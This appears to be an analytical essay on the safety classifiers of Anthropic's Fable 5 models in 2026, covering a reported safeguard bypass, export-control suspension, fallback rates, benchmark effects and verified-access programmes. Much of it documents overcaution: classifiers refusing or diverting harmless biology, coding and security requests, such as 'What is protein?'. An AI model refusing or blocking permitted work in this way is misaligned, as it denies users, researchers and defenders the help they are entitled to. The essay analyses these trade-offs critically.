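On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

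Fable 5 came back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more.

In the same announcement, Anthropic says it deliberately gives its classifiers a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

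Anthropic says the wide margin also limits what an attacker gains from many bypasses, a benefit the expected-cost rule leaves out. Many bypasses unlock only requests close to the classifier's boundary, and with a wide margin those requests are probably harmless. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon reported was of this kind.

However, a wide margin also gives people more to bypass. If a request inside the margin gets an answer, the safeguards can appear to have failed even if the answer is harmless. By Anthropic's account, the reported bypass exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked, but it still led to a suspension of almost three weeks.

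Users also had trouble telling what had changed. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) recalls that many people thought the model had become worse when it returned in July. An outside testing group showed within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The August rewrite

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. By then, flagged biology requests went to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help doctors and nurses more with clinical tasks. It still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology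 research or drug development.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules and checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

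If the new classifier catches every request that the old one caught and Anthropic still wants to divert, such requests made up at most 15% of the fallbacks before the update. That means that for each of them, the old classifier also diverted at least five or six requests that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer.

The announcement doesn't give a miss rate from before or after the change, and we can't calculate one from the 85% reduction in fallbacks. Suppose users sent 1,000 harmful or dual-use biology requests, and the old classifier caught 990 of them along with 9,010 harmless ones. Both of the new classifiers below cut fallbacks by 85%.

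| | Fallbacks | Harmful or dual-use requests caught | Harmless requests diverted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 10,000 | 990 | 9,010 | 1% |
| New classifier, if it is simply more accurate | 1,500 | 990 | 510 | 1% |
| New classifier, if it is also more lenient | 1,500 | 800 | 700 | 20% |

Anthropic's check makes a large rise in misses unlikely, but "generally" could describe either of the new classifiers. To tell them apart, we would need results from the old and new classifiers on the same harmful and dual-use requests, including disguised ones. Attackers would learn little from an overall miss rate about which requests get through, so secrecy is a weak reason for leaving it out.

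### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic published more about its cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the classifiers got the highest possible score on a test made of harmful cybersecurity requests. This is reassuring, but a perfect score can't show how the classifiers would do on harder cases, or whether the new version is weaker on them than the old one.

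The company also sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic had kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at cyberattacks. This follows the expected-cost rule, under which a more capable model should have a lower threshold because each miss does more harm.

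Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. These are different quantities. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not supposed to do, so some of the interventions that no longer happen were correct under the old rules. If such requests had caused 40 of every 100 interventions, allowing them would account for two-thirds of the reduction without any gain in accuracy. Anthropic acknowledges that the new permission explains part of the 60% but does not say how much.

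Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing across three of Anthropic's products, it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks fell into these two groups, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks would have concerned cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

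| Date | Published change | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Under 5% | Sessions with any fallback | – |
| 1 July | An increase, with no figure | Harmless coding requests flagged | The June classifier |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products | Fable 5 before the update |
| 1 September | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Fable 5's previous safeguards |
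| 9 November | About 55% fewer | Blocks of all kinds in three products | Fable 5.1 |

Multiplying these figures does not give a reliable estimate of the total reduction. The calculation would leave biology fallbacks at 9% of the original number, after cuts of 85% and then 40%, and cybersecurity blocks at 16%, after two cuts of 60%.

In August, the 85% figure covered all biology fallbacks. In September, Anthropic applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) applied it to medical or biology questions in general. The 40% figure from November covers all biology blocks, including blocks on research that Anthropic still intends to block.

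The starting point for cybersecurity is also unclear. If the July classifier raised interventions from 100 to 150 and the September update cut them by 60%, 60 would remain, a reduction of only 40% since June. Users also adapt, so the count can fall without any change to the classifier, as when a biologist gives up on Fable 5 after a week of fallbacks.

### What the false alarms cost

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports the best-known false alarm. Its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 answered the same question normally by the time the article appeared. thezvi couldn't get Fable 5 to discuss its own system card. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

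Complaints continued through the summer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the over-blocking as a running joke, but also mentions harmless requests that stopped users' sessions mid-task.

Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5's safeguards had rerouted routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics, which security workers do to find and stop attacks. One expert's account doesn't show how often this happened, but it is consistent with Anthropic's later finding that Fable 5 blocked much more defensive work than Fable 5.1.

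Independent evaluators had difficulty measuring the model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their reports from June. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity. Test questions are more scientific than most people's requests, so these rates overstate what an average user experienced, though they may be closer to what a scientist did.

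Vals AI scored the model in two ways, and its results separate the cost of a refusal from the cost of a fallback.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, while the science score dropped by about 38 percentage points. The fallback recovered that entire loss because Opus 4.8 could also answer the science questions.

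Agents' Last Exam shows a larger loss. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8, often partway through. The two groups contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

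The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to test the model for a different reason. Anthropic requires all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic uses the stored data to detect attacks that no single request reveals, so the missing test was also a result of the safeguards, though changing the threshold would not have prevented it.

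Fable 5.1 allowed a cleaner measurement, because Anthropic tested it alongside Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo notes that Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that were triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If chance played no part, the safeguards were triggered on at least 5% of the tasks, since each intervention can cause at most one failure, and Fable 5.1 lost about one in twelve of the successes it would otherwise have had.

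### Anthropic's argument for a wide margin

Anthropic's case for launching Fable 5 in this form rests on four premises:

- Misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.
- The classifier could not yet reliably separate harmless biology from dual-use work.
- Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.
- A fallback costs the user much less than a refusal.

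Anthropic has some evidence that misuse could be catastrophic. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find elsewhere, although Anthropic judged the model to be below its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapons. Under the expected-cost rule, a miss that harmful would justify a very low decision threshold.

The harm from a miss depends on what the answer adds. If someone planning to build a weapon asks what protein is, Fable 5's answer gives them nothing they couldn't get from Opus 4.8 or an encyclopedia. A miss on that question does almost no harm, even when the person asking is dangerous, so no weighting of misses against false alarms justifies diverting it. The danger of catastrophe supports a wide margin around research biology but does little to justify one around school biology.

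Anthropic replies in part that skilled attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This is a good reason to be cautious about requests that resemble research. It explains why the August update left virology and toxicology blocked, but not the protein question.

The limits of the classifier explain only some of the false alarms. Vaccine research is hard to tell from weapons research because both may involve growing the same pathogen, but a question about protein is easy to tell from either, and Fable 5 handled that question correctly within days. Anthropic says it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, so many of the false alarms came from how broadly it drew the rules. It could probably have exempted school-level questions before launch, but it would still have needed to test whether attackers could exploit the exemption, which would have taken some of the time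 it wanted to save.

The estimate of the delay seems fair, since the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after launch. Improving it before launch might have taken longer, because real use gave Anthropic examples of false alarms that it could not have collected in advance.

thezvi makes the strongest case for launching when Anthropic did. The alternative to Fable 5 was never Mythos 5 for everyone. It was Opus 4.8 for everyone, all of the time, so a user who fell back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of sessions was still better off than under a delay. Even a biologist lost little by comparison, since Opus 4.8 remained available as before. But Anthropic had at least three options, and this argument compares only two of them.

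| Choice on 9 June | Most users | Biology users | Harmful biology requests that Fable 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait two months | Opus 4.8 throughout | Opus 4.8 throughout | None during the wait |
| Launch with a wide margin | Fable 5 in over 95% of sessions | Opus 4.8 for most biology | Few, but the number is unknown |
| Launch with a narrower margin | Fable 5 in nearly all sessions | Fable 5 for everyday biology | Probably more, but the number is unknown |

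Launching with a wide margin is better for users than waiting, but it adds some risk of misuse. Choosing between a wide and a narrower margin requires knowing how many more harmful requests the narrower one would let through, and Anthropic has not published that figure. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in an early release. Goldman notes that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. This interest is a reason to want the unpublished figure, though it does not make the argument for launching early wrong.

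By a rough calculation, the wide margin could have been worthwhile. Suppose 250,000 of ten million sessions had a biology fallback, and the August classifier would have avoided 85% of these, or 212,500. If each one wasted half a minute, the loss is about 1,770 hours, roughly one person's working year. Preventing even a small chance of a biological attack would be worth more than that. But if the wide margin prevented no misuse that the narrower one would have missed, the lost time brought no benefit. The calculation leaves out research that people abandoned, which could easily be a larger loss than the wasted minutes.

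Half a minute is plausible only if a fallback is a minor inconvenience. The science scores from Vals AI are consistent with Anthropic's view that a fallback is a far better experience than a refusal. But developers who used Fable 5 through the API, the interface for other software, got an outright refusal unless they enabled the fallback themselves. And in Anthropic's own tests with OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task in which the safeguards intervened.

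A fallback changes the threshold in the same two ways as a review. If a needless fallback is only a tenth as bad as a needless refusal, a wider margin is justified, and a threshold of 1% drops to 0.1%. But Opus 4.8 also answers the harmful requests sent to it, unless it refuses or its safeguards block them. If its answer would do two-thirds as much harm as Fable 5's, the fallback prevents only the remaining third, and the threshold rises to 0.3%. The weaker the fallback model is in the dangerous field, the more harm each fallback prevents. This may be why Anthropic still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 rather than the newer Opus 5.

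### Different thresholds for different users

A single threshold applies the same limits to a virologist and an anonymous stranger. Anthropic's alternative is verified access. It checks who people are and what they do, then gives those it verifies the same model with more permissive safeguards. It does this through the Life Sciences Verification Program for biology and medicine, and the Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work.

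Vetting works by lowering the base rate of harmful questions. Suppose one miss is as bad as 5,000 needless fallbacks, so the classifier should divert any question with more than a 0.02% chance of being harmful. A virology question from an unknown user has, say, a 0.1% chance, so the classifier should divert it. Now suppose vetting admits 90% of legitimate applicants and only 1% of malicious ones. The odds that the same question is harmful are then 90 times lower among admitted users, or about 0.001%, and the model should answer it. If the classifier's scores don't change, vetting is equivalent to raising the threshold for vetted users from 0.02% to about 1.8%.

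A false alarm also costs a professional more, because it may interrupt a long project. This justifies a still higher threshold for vetted users.

The programmes took months to reach the people who needed them. At launch in June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks. By 1 September, it had worked with the US government to enrol the first participants in its life sciences programme, and hoped to open enrolment more widely soon. Its cybersecurity programme did not yet include Mythos, and only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic was inviting organisations in both fields to apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the meantime, the August update had helped patients and students much more than working biologists, whose research requests still went to an Opus model.

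Vetting can also miss dangerous users. A thief who takes over a verified account, or an employee who turns against a laboratory, gets the more permissive safeguards. Each miss could be worse than one on Fable, because the model withholds less. Vetting also favours people an institution can vouch for, so an independent researcher with the same harmless question may be left with the public threshold.

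Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos and scans their code for vulnerabilities, without joining the Cyber Verification Program. The product restricts what people can do with the model, so Anthropic needs to know less about who they are. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because a tool that designs proteins for medicine could also design harmful ones.
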